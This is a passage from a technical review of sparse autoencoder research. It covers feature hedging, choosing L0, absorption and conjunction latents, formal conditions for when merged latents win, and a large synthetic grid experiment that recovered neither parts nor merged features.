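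Snap loss recovered the first feature in all the one-latent tests with correlated features. With 20 features and five latents, it also worked well when each feature without a latent appeared in about 10% of the inputs, but not at 15%. It also failed when a general feature always appeared with at least one of 14 specific ones. On language models, it made no clear difference.

### When a feature has a latent that may not fire

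In *Sparse but Wrong*, the autoencoder has a latent for every feature, but an input may contain more features than the number of latents that can fire. Suppose red and triangle are both present at strength 1 and only the "red" latent fires. The reconstruction is then missing triangle, so the squared error is 1. The table shows what happens if the "red" latent also reads and writes one tenth as much triangle as red.

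| Input | Error with a clean "red" latent | Error with the tilted latent |
|---|---|---|
| Red and triangle, only "red" fires | 1 | 0.80 |
| Red and triangle, both latents fire | 0 | 0.02 |
| Red alone | 0 | 0.01 |

The tilt lowers the error by 0.20 on the first kind of input and raises it by at most 0.02 on the others. Halving the tilt would roughly halve the reduction but cut the increase to a quarter. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, however rare the first kind of input is.

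Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for any number of features, assuming a TopK autoencoder with tied weights and no offsets. If some inputs contain more features than the latents allowed to fire, the factored solution is not even a local minimum of the squared error. The mixture with the lowest error can include a large share of a second feature. In their worked example, red appears alone in 40% of the inputs and with triangle in another 40%, and only one latent may fire. A latent that represents only red has an average error of 0.4, while one that combines red and triangle in the ratio 6 to 4 has an average error of 0.154.

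The proof without offsets predicts a positive mixture for any two features that co-occur, whether or not they are correlated. But in the trained five-feature autoencoder, latents for uncorrelated features did not mix, and negative correlations produced negative components. Both results better fit the calculation that includes an offset.

Where the threshold falls also depends on BatchTopK. Under ordinary TopK with k = 2, any input with three or more features would lose at least one of them. If the five features were independent, this would affect about 32% of inputs. BatchTopK can activate more latents on those inputs and fewer on others, so an average of 2 latents per input is enough.

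### Too low and too high

The larger model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations. Feature 0 appears in 34.5% of the inputs, and the frequencies fall steadily to 5% for feature 49. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, although these frequencies add up to about 9.9. They trained autoencoders with L0 at 5, 11 and 18.

At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned every feature. At 5, every latent contained pieces of correlated features, and the latents for common features were affected most. At 18, the autoencoder again mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

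These errors have different causes. If L0 is too low, mixing features lowers the loss. If it is too high, the correct dictionary still reconstructs everything, but so do other dictionaries. For example, an autoencoder could replace its "triangle" latent with one for "triangle minus red". To reconstruct a triangle without red, it would activate this latent together with "red", so that the two amounts of red cancel. That takes one more active latent than necessary, which a high L0 allows.

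An earlier blog post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, shows the same contrast in more steps. It uses 20 features, with feature 0 positively correlated with all the others, and a true L0 of roughly 5.

| L0 of the autoencoder | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | Stronger mixing, and latents for the more common features no longer match them |
| 4 | Feature 0 mixed into all the other latents |
| 5 | All features recovered |
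| 6 | Some latents slightly wrong, with no systematic pattern |
| 8 | Most latents badly wrong, still with no systematic pattern |

The post also describes a run in which L0 fell slowly from 10 to 2. The latents for rare features degraded most while L0 was above 5, and those for common features degraded most once it was below 5. The "triangle minus red" example suggests why rare features were more affected at higher L0. The substitution needs an extra active latent only when triangle appears without red, so it adds little to the average L0 if triangles are rare.

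Starting L0 too high is safer than starting it too low. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 gradually to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and kept it there for another 5,000. Autoencoders that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but those that started at 2 kept many incorrect latents, probably because the mixtures they had learned were a local minimum.

Training can also combine a low L0 with a high one. The blog post adds the reconstruction error with four active latents to the error with eight times an adjustable weight. With a weight of 1, feature 0 had its own latent but was still mixed into others. With a weight of 20, the autoencoder recovered all 20 features, even though neither four nor eight was the true L0.

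### Why the correct dictionary looks worse

Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders by plotting reconstruction quality against L0 and preferring the one with the lower error at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this practice by manually setting one autoencoder's encoder and decoder to the 50 true features, then limiting how many of its latents could fire.

With L0 at 5, the handmade autoencoder had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained one reached 2.73. The handmade autoencoder must omit about six of the eleven features in an average input, and its active latents contain nothing of the missing ones. The trained autoencoder's latents supply a little of each missing feature, based on which features tend to occur together.

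The difference was even larger at an L0 of 1 or 2, where the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much of the variance as the handmade one, although their latents barely resembled any true feature. At an L0 of 11, the two autoencoders had the same dictionary. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion blog post, concludes that researchers using such a plot would reject a perfect dictionary for a wrong one.

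Low error at a fixed L0 is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts, unless L0 is known to be high enough. The two criteria also disagree outside this model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how often the features appeared and found that Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active latents one after another, had the best reconstruction, but Matryoshka autoencoders had the best scores for feature quality.

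### Detecting a wrong L0

Someone who does not know the true features needs another way to choose L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure based on how strongly the decoder directions overlap with the inputs. It takes four steps:

1. Subtract the decoder's offset from each input in a batch.
2. Take the dot product of each result with every decoder direction, whether or not the latent fires.
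3. Put the values for the whole batch in one list, from highest to lowest.
4. Read off the value at position n times the number of inputs.

The number n should be well above any plausible L0, so that the nth value belongs to a latent that ought to be inactive. If the features are perpendicular and each latent represents only one of them, an inactive latent has a dot product near zero with the input. If the "red" latent also contains some triangle, it has a positive dot product with every triangle, including green ones, so more mixing raises the nth value.

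They trained autoencoders on the 50-feature data with L0 from 2 to 25, using five random starts for each value. The measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both values of n they tried, 12 and 18. It was almost flat just above 11, so an L0 that was too low was easier to detect than one slightly too high.

The average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions was also lowest at 11. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same extra feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their similarity is 0.09 instead of zero. Till had proposed adding essentially the same average to the loss, but here it is used to compare trained autoencoders. It can miss some mixtures, such as those in the narrow tied autoencoders described earlier, where negative components kept the latents perpendicular.

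Some training methods may need less tuning. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own threshold, below which its activation is zero, and controls L0 through a penalty. On the toy data, a wide range of penalty coefficients led to an L0 close to 11.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Their measure rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents were also best at predicting known properties of the text at roughly that L0. Most of the public autoencoders they checked had an L0 below 100, which suggests that many autoencoders are too sparse. But a single correct L0 may not exist for a real model, since at an L0 of 750 the distribution of dot products suggested that the limit was too high for some latents and too low for others.

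Setting L0 correctly would not remove hedging caused by missing latents. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and found that a very low L0 increased it, but width had a much larger effect.

### Partial mixtures and conjunction latents

A hedged latent for red includes some of the triangle feature but still fires on red circles, so it is a distorted detector of a single part. A true "red triangle" latent detects the combination and fires only when both features are present. Toy experiments have produced both kinds of latent.

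| Experiment | What the latent writes | When it fires | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four features, eight latents | Two features equally | Only when both are present | Conjunction latent |
| Absorption with perfect pairing, specific latent | The specific and general features equally | Only when both are present | Conjunction latent |
| Two features, one latent | Mostly the first feature, with some of the second | Whenever the first is present | Partial mixture |
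| Five features, L0 at 1.8 | Its own feature, plus or minus some of feature 0 | Not reported | Partial mixture, judging by direction |
| 50 features, L0 at 5 | Pieces of many correlated features | Not reported | Partial mixture, judging by direction |

Judging a latent by its direction alone can be misleading. In the first one-latent example above, the mixed latent has a cosine of 0.96 with the first feature, so it would count as a successful recovery under Plascencia's cut-off of 0.95. In the second example, the latent's cosines with the two features are 0.76 and 0.65, so it would count as merged. Yet both latents fire whenever the first feature is present, with or without the second.

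*Sparse but Wrong* therefore does not show that a low L0 produces "red triangle" latents. Its autoencoders had exactly as many latents as features, so they had no spare latent for a combination. A spare latent can change the best solution. Suppose one latent points towards red, one towards triangle and one halfway between them, and only one of the three may fire. The table shows the dot product of each latent with each input, at strength 1.

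| Input | "Red" | "Triangle" | "Red triangle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alone | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Triangle alone | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Red and triangle | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

TopK keeps only the largest value in each row, so the combination latent fires only on the pair, and all three reconstructions are exact. Because only one latent can be active at a time, the encoder does not need the negative weights that the ReLU autoencoder needed in Till's example. With only two latents, no dictionary could reconstruct all three inputs exactly under the same limit.

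## Exact conditions for when a combination wins

If an autoencoder has fewer latents than features, it has to leave something out, and what it should leave out depends on which features occur together and how often. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, worked out exact conditions for three features and two latents. Other recent work gives thresholds for a feature that never appears alone and for families of related features. All these results depend on simplifying assumptions, and relaxing just one changes some thresholds a lot.

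The three features are perpendicular and have strength 1 whenever they are present. The autoencoder is a TopK model without offsets. The most restrictive assumption is that a latent writes a feature either at full strength or not at all, which makes every reconstruction a sum of whole features. (A "red triangle" latent writes red plus triangle, a vector of length √2.)

### Counting mismatched features

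Under these assumptions, the squared error on an input is a count:

error = |S| + |Ŝ| − 2|S ∩ Ŝ|

Here S is the set of features in the input, Ŝ is the set in the reconstruction, and vertical bars denote the size of a set. Each missing or extra feature adds 1 to the error. If the input is a red triangle and the reconstruction is a red circle, the error is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, because triangle is missing and circle is extra.

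Call the features i, j and k. Let p_ij be the share of inputs that contain i and j but not k, p_j the share that contain only j, and so on. Suppose i is the rarest feature and both latents can fire at once. The best factored dictionary then has one latent for j and one for k, and its error is 1 whenever i is present. The alternative dictionary has one latent for i and j together and another for k.

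| Features present | Error with "j" and "k" | Error with "i and j" and "k" |
|---|---|---|
| i | 1 | 1 |
| j | 0 | 1 |
| k | 0 | 0 |
| i, j | 1 | 0 |
| i, k | 1 | 1 |
| j, k | 0 | 1 |
| i, j, k | 1 | 0 |

When only one of i and j is present, the combined latent costs 1 whether or not it fires. If it fires, it adds a feature that is absent, and if it stays silent, it misses one that is present. The two dictionaries differ in four rows, and the combination has the lower average error when

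p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk

The left side is the share of inputs that contain both i and j, and the right side is the share that contain j without i. So the combination wins exactly when more than half of the inputs that contain j also contain i, regardless of how often k appears.

Suppose i appears in 5% of the inputs, j in 6%, and the two together in 4%. Leaving out i adds 0.05 to the average loss. Combining i with j adds 0.03, because one of them appears without the other in 3% of the inputs.

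If the features are independent, the chance of i is the same with or without j, so a combination wins only if i appears in more than half of all inputs. Since i is the rarest of the three, the other two must also appear in more than half, so the data is not sparse. In this model, sparse features therefore favour a combination only if they occur together much more often than by chance.

The two common features may also be the ones to combine. A dictionary with "j and k" and "i" beats one with "j" and "k" when

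p_i + p_ijk > p_j + p_k

This means that j and k occur apart less often than i occurs at all. In Till's example, learning a combination left no latent for a rare feature, whereas here, merging two features that almost always occur together frees a latent for the rare one.

Mencattini and colleagues call these dictionaries "hedged". The name may be misleading, because they define the combined latent as firing when both features are present, while the hedged latents in the earlier experiments on narrow autoencoders fired whenever their main feature was present.

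### A combination with a fallback

Another option is to spend both latents on i and j. One represents the two together, the other represents j when i is absent, and no latent represents k. Mencattini and colleagues call this feature splitting. If both latents may fire, it beats the dictionary with "j" and "k" when

p_ij > p_k + p_ik + p_jk

After adding p_ijk to both sides, the condition is that the share of inputs with both i and j must exceed the share with k.

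Suppose 20% of the inputs contain both i and j, 20% contain only j, 10% contain only k, 2% contain only i, and the rest are empty. The condition holds because 0.2 is greater than 0.1. The table gives the average error of four dictionaries when at most two latents can be active and when at most one can.

| Latents | Error, limit of two | Error, limit of one |
|---|---|---|
| "i" and "j" | 0.10 | 0.30 |
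| "j" and "k" | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| "i and j" and "k" | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| "i and j" and "j alone" | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With a limit of two, the split dictionary beats "j" and "k", as the condition predicts. But the factored dictionary with "i" and "j" is better still, and this is true in general because separate latents for i and j can reconstruct everything the split dictionary can, and also i by itself. The paper introduces the condition for cases where "j" and "k" is the best factored dictionary, but the condition can never hold in those cases. That dictionary is best only if k is at least as common as i, which is always at least as common as i and j together.

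A limit of one changes this. The factored dictionary with "j" and "k" then has an error of 1 on inputs with i alone or with any two features, and an error of 2 on inputs with all three. The split dictionary has an error of 1 on i alone, k alone, j with k, and all three, and an error of 2 on i with k. Subtracting one from the other shows that the split dictionary wins when

p_ij + p_ijk > p_k + p_ik

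This means i and j must occur together more often than k occurs without j. (The paper gives this inequality the same label as the line above, for a dictionary whose fallback is "i alone", but the derivation shows that the fallback here is "j alone".) In the example, the split dictionary now has the lowest error of the four, at 0.12.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that hedging and splitting can both arise in narrow autoencoders and have the same cause. Their conditions support this when the limit is one, but when it is two, only a merger can beat the best factored dictionary. That result fits the older view that pressure towards sparsity causes splitting and absorption.

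### Joint occurrence or correlation?

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso concluded from the experiments in *Feature Hedging* that correlation between features causes the mixing in narrow autoencoders. Mencattini and colleagues disagree. They regard correlation as at best a proxy, because their conditions contain only the probabilities of features occurring together and don't compare these with what would be expected if the features were independent.

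Two cases illustrate their point. In both, the three features are equally common and k is independent of the others.

| Share of inputs with each feature | Share with i and j | Share expected by chance | Error if i is left out | Error if i and j share a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 36% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 2% | 0.25% | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The combination wins in the first row even though i and j are uncorrelated, but it loses to the factored dictionary in the second, where they occur together eight times as often as by chance.

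This depends on the absence of offsets, however. As the earlier hedging calculation showed, a decoder offset supplies the average amount of i in inputs without j, and a latent that fires whenever j is present adds only the difference. A latent that must write all of i or none should therefore include it when

(chance of i when j is present) − (chance of i when j is absent) > 1/2

For independent features the difference is zero, so combining them never helps, however common they are. Most sparse autoencoders, including those in the hedging experiments, have a decoder offset, so correlation is a better guide than joint occurrence to whether a combination wins. The reverse is true for autoencoders without offsets.

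The threshold of one half depends on another assumption, that latents write whole features. If the latent for j could write any fraction t of i, the best t without an offset would equal the probability that i is present when j is. Allowing only whole features rounds this fraction to 0 or 1, so the threshold falls at one half. An autoencoder with ordinary weights can learn a t of 0.2, which is why the hedging experiments found mixtures well below the threshold.

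The counting rule overstates the error of a shared latent because it assumes that latents reconstruct whole features. A real latent pointing halfway between i and j would activate less when only one of them is present and reconstruct half of each, for an error of 0.5 instead of 1. If three independent features each appear in 10% of the inputs, leaving one out gives an average error of 0.10. Sharing a latent between two of them gives 0.18 under the counting rule but only 0.09 with graded activations, so the shared latent can win even though 10% is far below the one half that the counting rule requires.

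A training run in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Mencattini and colleagues trained an autoencoder with three latents, at most two of them active, on four perpendicular features that each appeared with probability 0.2. It started close to a factored solution, then rotated into mixtures, and its error fell below the lowest a factored dictionary could reach. If the features were independent, the counting rule gives an error of about 0.21 for the best factored dictionary and 0.32 for one that merges two features, so it predicts that the factored one wins. With graded activations, however, the merged dictionary's error is about 0.17. The conditions are more useful for showing which probabilities matter than for predicting where a trained autoencoder will switch to combinations.

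### The price of a factored dictionary

The counting rule also gives a simple law for factored dictionaries. If each latent represents one feature and fires only when that feature is present, every firing latent removes exactly 1 from the error. On average, therefore,

squared error + number of active latents = number of features present

Mencattini and colleagues call this a conservation law. If inputs contain two features and activate 1.5 latents on average, the error must be 0.5. The law does not apply to a combination latent, because it removes 2 from the error each time its pair appears but counts as only one active latent.

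In the coloured-shapes example, two colours and two shapes lie in perpendicular directions. Four combination latents reconstruct every two-hot input with one latent active, while a factored dictionary limited to one active latent has an error of 1.

A theorem in the paper generalises this example. Suppose that combinations give the lowest error for a limit of K active latents, and that no factored dictionary can match this error within the limit. Any factored dictionary that matches it must then use more than K latents on average. The lowest average it can reach is the average number of features per input, minus the largest error that a factored dictionary can have without exceeding the combinations' error.

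The paper treats this as part of a three-way trade-off between the number of active latents (rate), the squared error (distortion) and the amount of mixing (polysemanticity). Each latent's mixing score is 1 minus its highest squared cosine similarity with any feature, and the paper averages these scores across latents. A latent for red scores 0, and a "red triangle" latent scores 0.5.

One theorem holds without any of the simplifying assumptions. If we lower the amount of mixing we accept, the lowest achievable error at a given rate cannot fall, because a stricter limit only removes autoencoders from the allowed set. The theorem does not guarantee that the error increases, and for some data it stays the same.

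The trade-off also appeared in TopK autoencoders trained on 20 features in six dimensions, where autoencoders with less mixing had higher error at the same rate. Inputs had about 0.6 features on average. The experimenters varied the limit on active latents from 1 to 8 and penalized mixing at several strengths, using seven random starts. The closed formulas require perpendicular directions, and 20 directions in six dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so the trade-off extends beyond the case the formulas cover.

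Mencattini and colleagues infer that reducing mixing without increasing the rate or error requires changing the training data, not the architecture or optimiser. This does not follow from their three-feature conditions, which fix the width at two latents. With three latents that may all fire, the factored dictionary has no error. Extra width helps less when the problem is the limit on active latents, as the coloured shapes show.

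The paper also uses the trade-off to test interpretability metrics for real autoencoders, where nobody knows the features. If one autoencoder has both a lower rate and a lower error than another, it should usually score higher on a good measure of mixing. On TopK autoencoders for Gemma, a metric that uses a language model as judge gave the opposite order in 89% of such pairs, and a simpler probing metric did so in 35%. But the theorem applies only to the least mixed autoencoder possible at each rate and error, so two particular autoencoders can break the pattern even when the metric is sound.

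### A feature that never appears alone

None of these conditions involves an L1 penalty. For that case, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses the general open problem of when every optimal dictionary matches the true features and when it merges features that occur together. He asks for an answer in terms of the overlap between feature directions, the sparsity, the number of samples and the correlations between features.

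Plascencia reports a small solved case from the research agenda behind this problem. It has two features, a parent and a child that appears only when the parent does. The best dictionary has one direction for the parent, one for the pair, and none for the child alone. This is the absorbed solution that Chanin and colleagues found in their toy autoencoder.

The theorem assumes exact coding, where each input gets the best possible activations for the dictionary instead of activations computed by an encoder. The proof is short if both features always have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. As noted earlier, the activations in any reconstruction add up to at least its length. For an input of length a and a reconstruction of length z, the loss is therefore at least (z − a)² + λz, which has a minimum of λa − λ²/4 as long as λ is below 2a. A latent that points in the input's direction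 reaches this minimum.

There are only two kinds of non-empty input, the parent alone and the parent and child together, so a dictionary with two latents can have one in the direction of each. No other dictionary can have a lower loss, even with more latents. When λ is 0.1, the loss on a parent-child pair is 0.139 with this dictionary and 0.195 with separate parent and child latents.

The result holds for any λ between 0 and 2 and does not depend on how common the child is. An earlier proof showed that the loss falls along a path from the factored solution to the absorbed one. This argument shows that the absorbed solution has the lowest possible loss.

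This result requires that the child never appear alone. If it sometimes does, two latents have to cover three kinds of input, and for a small λ the best solution is the partial absorption described earlier. The parent's share in the child's latent is then roughly λ/2 times the ratio of pairs to appearances of the child alone. With λ at 0.02 and pairs nine times as common as the child alone, that share is about 0.09.

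These results describe the best dictionary, but training may produce a different one. When Plascencia ran the large experiment that the agenda proposes, no trained autoencoder had a latent that met its definition of a merger.

### One latent for a whole family

A parent feature like fruit often has many children, such as apple, banana and pear. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a single latent for the whole family gives a lower loss than one latent for each child.

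In the model, the parent has a direction v of length 1. Each child's direction is v plus α times a direction of its own, and these individual directions are perpendicular to v and to one another. When α is small, the children's directions are nearly the same. If k children are present, the input is the sum of their directions, which contains k times v. The L0 penalty adds λ for each active latent, regardless of the size of its activation.

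There are two ways to represent the input:

- One latent per child reconstructs it exactly and costs λk.
- One family latent writes k times v and misses what is individual about each child. It costs λ plus an error of α²k.

The family latent is cheaper when λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

When α² is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two children, 0.375 for three and about 0.28 for ten. It approaches α² as the number of children grows. With one child present, both options use one latent, so the family latent never gives a lower loss.

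This family latent fires when any of the children is present and discards the differences between them, while a conjunction latent such as "red triangle" requires a particular set of features and keeps them all. Zhang and colleagues call their effect absorption but distinguish it from the kind in *A is for Absorption*, where a general latent fails to fire on some of its examples.

The formula compares only two strategies, and others can do better. If two children are present, an autoencoder with child latents could use just one of them, at a higher activation. With α² at 0.25, the error is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the family latent, and the number of active latents is the same. So the family latent is never the best choice for two children if the child latents are available. A separate latent for each set of children would give no error with one active latent, but the number of sets grows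 very quickly with the size of the family.

The type of penalty matters even more. Suppose we replace the L0 penalty with an L1 penalty and give every decoder direction length 1. The activations of the child latents then add up to k√(1 + α²), compared with k for the family latent. This small saving outweighs the error only if λ is greater than 1 + √(1 + α²), which is always more than 2. At such a high λ, a latent for an ordinary feature of strength 1 would not fire. An L1 penalty therefore does little to favor this particular simplification.

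To check the formula, Zhang and colleagues generated 20,000 inputs for each of 30 combinations of family size and α², with each child present with probability 0.3. For every input with at least two children, they computed the loss under both strategies, then found the λ at which the family latent had the lower loss for half of these inputs. This λ differed from the predicted value by at most 5.3% across the 30 cases. The result shows that the most common number of children adequately represents the full range. They trained no autoencoders for this check, so it doesn't show whether autoencoders follow the rule.

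A smaller test did train TopK autoencoders, on 16 combinations. In 12 of them, the change from child latents to a family latent happened within one step of the predicted limit on active latents. The other four all had families of 16, and the autoencoders kept a family latent along with latents for what distinguished the children from each other. TopK autoencoders have no λ, so the agreement is looser than in the computed test.

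The formula had mixed results on the language model Pythia-160m. The experimenters preregistered a prediction that an estimated threshold would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with a measure of absorption across 50 word families, but the correlation was +0.41. They traced this to the effect of family size, developed a different measure on the same families, and finalized it before testing new families. On these, the correlations were −0.605 and −0.914 in the two layers tested. The second measure held up, but this supports the formula less strongly than a successful first test would have.

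### Comparing the thresholds

Every threshold so far describes which dictionary has the lowest loss. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* instead proves that its training algorithm recovers every feature when the data fit the paper's statistical model. The algorithm uses no L1 penalty or fixed number of active latents, but adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires sparsely without dying. The autoencoder has tied weights, which also discouraged combinations in the earlier toy experiments.

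The table lists the main thresholds, including those calculated from the earlier experiments. Values of λ for L0 and L1 penalties are not interchangeable.

| Quantity | When a combination or mixture wins | Penalty | Width | Proved or measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of i when j is present | Above 1/2 | TopK, limit of two | 2 latents, 3 features | Proved by Mencattini and colleagues for whole-feature latents without offsets |
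| Share of inputs with i and j, for "i and j" with "j alone" to beat "j" and "k" | Above the share with k but not j | TopK, limit of one | 2 latents, 3 features | Proved under the same assumptions |
| How often a child appears without its parent | Never, for full absorption at any λ between 0 and 2 | L1 | 2 latents, 2 features | Proved for exact coding and strength 1 |
| λ for one family latent to replace k child latents | Above α²k/(k − 1) | L0 | 1 family latent or one latent per child | Proved by Zhang and colleagues for these two strategies; 12 of 16 trained TopK cases agreed |
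| Rate of the rare feature in Till's example | Below λ(2 − √2)q/(1 − λ), where q is the rate of the common pair | L1 | 3 latents, 3 features | Calculated for exact reconstruction |
| Co-occurrence rate of two features when a latent is spare | Above 0 | L1 | More latents than features | Calculated; training merged one pair of six |
| Share of one-hot inputs among coloured shapes in a plane | Below 22% for independent strengths, 59% for equal strengths | L1 | 4 latents, 4 features | Calculated; some trained autoencoders still learned combinations at 75% |
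| Number of latents allowed to fire | Below the number of features in some inputs | TopK | As many latents as features | Proved for tied weights without offsets; measured with BatchTopK at an average of 1.8 when the true value was 2 |

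## Larger synthetic tests, and a grid that found neither parts nor combinations

In September 2026, Plascencia reported trying to find where autoencoders trained on data with 256 features switch from recovering the parts to merging them. None of the 3,500 training runs produced either recovery or mergers.

The experiment follows a protocol that Levine's research agenda lists as open problem MAIS-O43. The features are 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, so they overlap. Each appears independently in 1 of every 32 inputs, at a strength between 1 and 2, so an input contains eight features on average. The protocol also sorts the features into 128 pairs and makes a fraction γ of the pairs nested. The child in a nested pair can appear only when its parent does, which reduces its frequency to 1 in 1,024 inputs.

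The full grid has eleven values of γ from 0 to 1, five of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01, and widths of 128, 256 and 512. The autoencoder has a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and no decoder offset. Each of its 200,000 updates uses all 262,144 training inputs, and training 20 autoencoders at a width of 256 took about ten hours. Plascencia therefore ran ten of the 165 combinations of settings, with 20 random starts each. A feature counts as "matched" if it has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

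| γ | λ | Width | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of 0.90 or more | Matched features | Density of active latents, relative to the true density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.580 | 0 | 0% | 15.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.589 | 0 | 0% | 16.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.472 | 2.2 | 0% | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 256 | 0.512 | 9.6 | 0.1% | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 256 | 0.572 | 15.4 | 0.1% | 12.8 |
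| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.727 | 23.1 | 0.5% | 19.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.584 | 0 | 0% | 20.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.538 | 0.1 | 0% | 24.3 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.473 | 0.2 | 0% | 27.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.712 | 34.3 | 3.6% | 9.9 |

No run recovered all the features, and no latent met the definition of a merger. Yet the autoencoders reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, with an error of about 0.1% of the squared length or less. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. The latents are closer to the features than random directions would be, since 256 random directions would give a median best cosine of only about 0.34, but they are still far from matching them. The codes are also 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones.

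The best λ was 0.003. Doubling the width at λ = 0.001 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, more than any other change did. It also raised the median cosine by 0.14, but changing λ had a larger effect on that median, moving it from 0.472 to 0.727. The wider autoencoder had a smaller fraction of its latents active per input but a larger number of them, about 120 compared with 78 at half the width. The data had about six features per input.

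At the best λ, another 200,000 updates raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Ordinary minibatch training, which uses a random 4,096 inputs per update, reached 0.739 and was 64 times faster. Plascencia used this method to train 3,300 more autoencoders, covering the entire grid. Again there were no recoveries and no mergers, and the highest average share of matched features was 4.6%. A third of these runs could not have recovered every feature, because they had only 128 latents.

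All the runs used the same 256 directions, so they are strong evidence about random starts but weaker evidence about other dictionaries.

### Strict definitions and rare children

Full recovery is a demanding standard. Even if each feature had an independent 99% chance of a match, an autoencoder would recover all 256 only about 8% of the time. But lowering the cut-off to 0.90 would still leave more than 200 features unmatched at every setting in the table.

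The definition of a merger is much stricter than the definition of recovery. A recovered feature may be up to 18 degrees from its latent, but a merged latent must lie within about 3 degrees of the plane that contains its two features. A latent that combined two features and a little of a third would not count as a merger, so the results rule out only clean mergers. The median cosine of 0.73 doesn't settle whether the latents are looser mixtures, because an equal mixture of two perpendicular features would give a similar value, 0.71.

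Nesting made almost no difference. At λ = 0.01, the median cosine stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 up to γ = 0.5 and fell to 0.47 at γ = 1. In the minibatch grid, the best share of matched features was 4.6% without nesting and 4.5% when every pair was nested. The small effect is surprising because the nested-pair theorem predicts mergers, at least for two features and exact coding.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a similar conclusion from a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet, for an L1 penalty, exact coding and a decoder offset. For two latents, the condition works as follows:

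1. Take the inputs on which the first latent is silent.
2. For each of them, subtract the second latent's overall average activation from its activation on that input, and divide the result by the average.
3. The cosine between the two decoder directions, with its sign reversed, must lie between the smallest and largest of these values.

If the first latent detects a parent and the second detects its child, the second is always inactive when the first is inactive. Every value in step 2 is then −1, so the cosine would have to be 1, which is impossible for two different directions. Separate latents for a parent and its child are therefore never optimal. For independent features as rare as those in the grid, the values range from −1 to about 40, so any cosine is allowed.

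But the incentive to merge was small. A child appears in only 1 in 32 of its parent's appearances, so even at γ = 1, merging all 128 pairs would lower the L1 penalty by less than 2%. A child also appears only about 256 times in the training data, compared with 8,192 times for an ordinary feature. Raising γ therefore makes features rarer as well as nested, and Plascencia acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Keeping the children's frequency fixed as γ changes would separate them.

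### Crowding and weak penalties

The features may have been too crowded. When an input contains k features with random directions in d dimensions, their combined interference along any other direction is typically about √(k/d) times the strength of one feature. The table compares the grid on this measure with the 2022 test by Sharkey and colleagues and an experiment from *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025).

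| Experiment | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Interference | Autoencoder | Features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 | ReLU, L1 penalty | Almost all |
| Plascencia, γ = 0 | 256 | 64 | 8 | 0.35 | ReLU, L1 penalty | At most 4.6% |
| Plascencia, γ = 1 | 256 | 64 | 4.1 | 0.25 | ReLU, L1 penalty | At most 4.5% |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | About 10 | 0.11 | ReLU, L1 penalty | 0% |
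| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | About 10 | 0.11 | TopK | 84.9% |

The grid is the most crowded of the three, and theory gives some reason to expect crowding to matter. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder shrinks features that overlap with many others and can lose them altogether. But crowding cannot be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues used the same cut-off of 0.95 on much less crowded data, though they compared the features with encoder directions and Plascencia used decoder directions. Their ReLU autoencoder still found nothing, while TopK found most of the features. The grid included no TopK autoencoders, so its result may not extend to them.

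The penalty may also have been too weak. Plascencia halves the squared error, so the largest λ in the grid corresponds to 0.02 in the loss formula given at the start. Sharkey and colleagues had good recovery with λ between about 0.015 and 0.15, but their features were on average only a third as strong as Plascencia's. Multiplying every strength by three has the same effect on the best solution as dividing λ by three, so the grid's largest penalty is equivalent to about 0.007 in the Sharkey experiment, and all five penalties were below the range that had worked there.

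If that were the only problem, the largest λ should have given the best result. Instead, the median cosine fell from 0.727 to 0.584 as λ rose from 0.003 to 0.01, and the codes became denser. Plascencia notes that this is consistent with L1 shrinkage but does not claim to have isolated the cause. For a clean latent with an activation between 1 and 2, the shrinkage would be only 0.01, which seems too small to matter. It would matter more if the activation were already spread thinly over a hundred or more latents.

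### How training can miss the best dictionary

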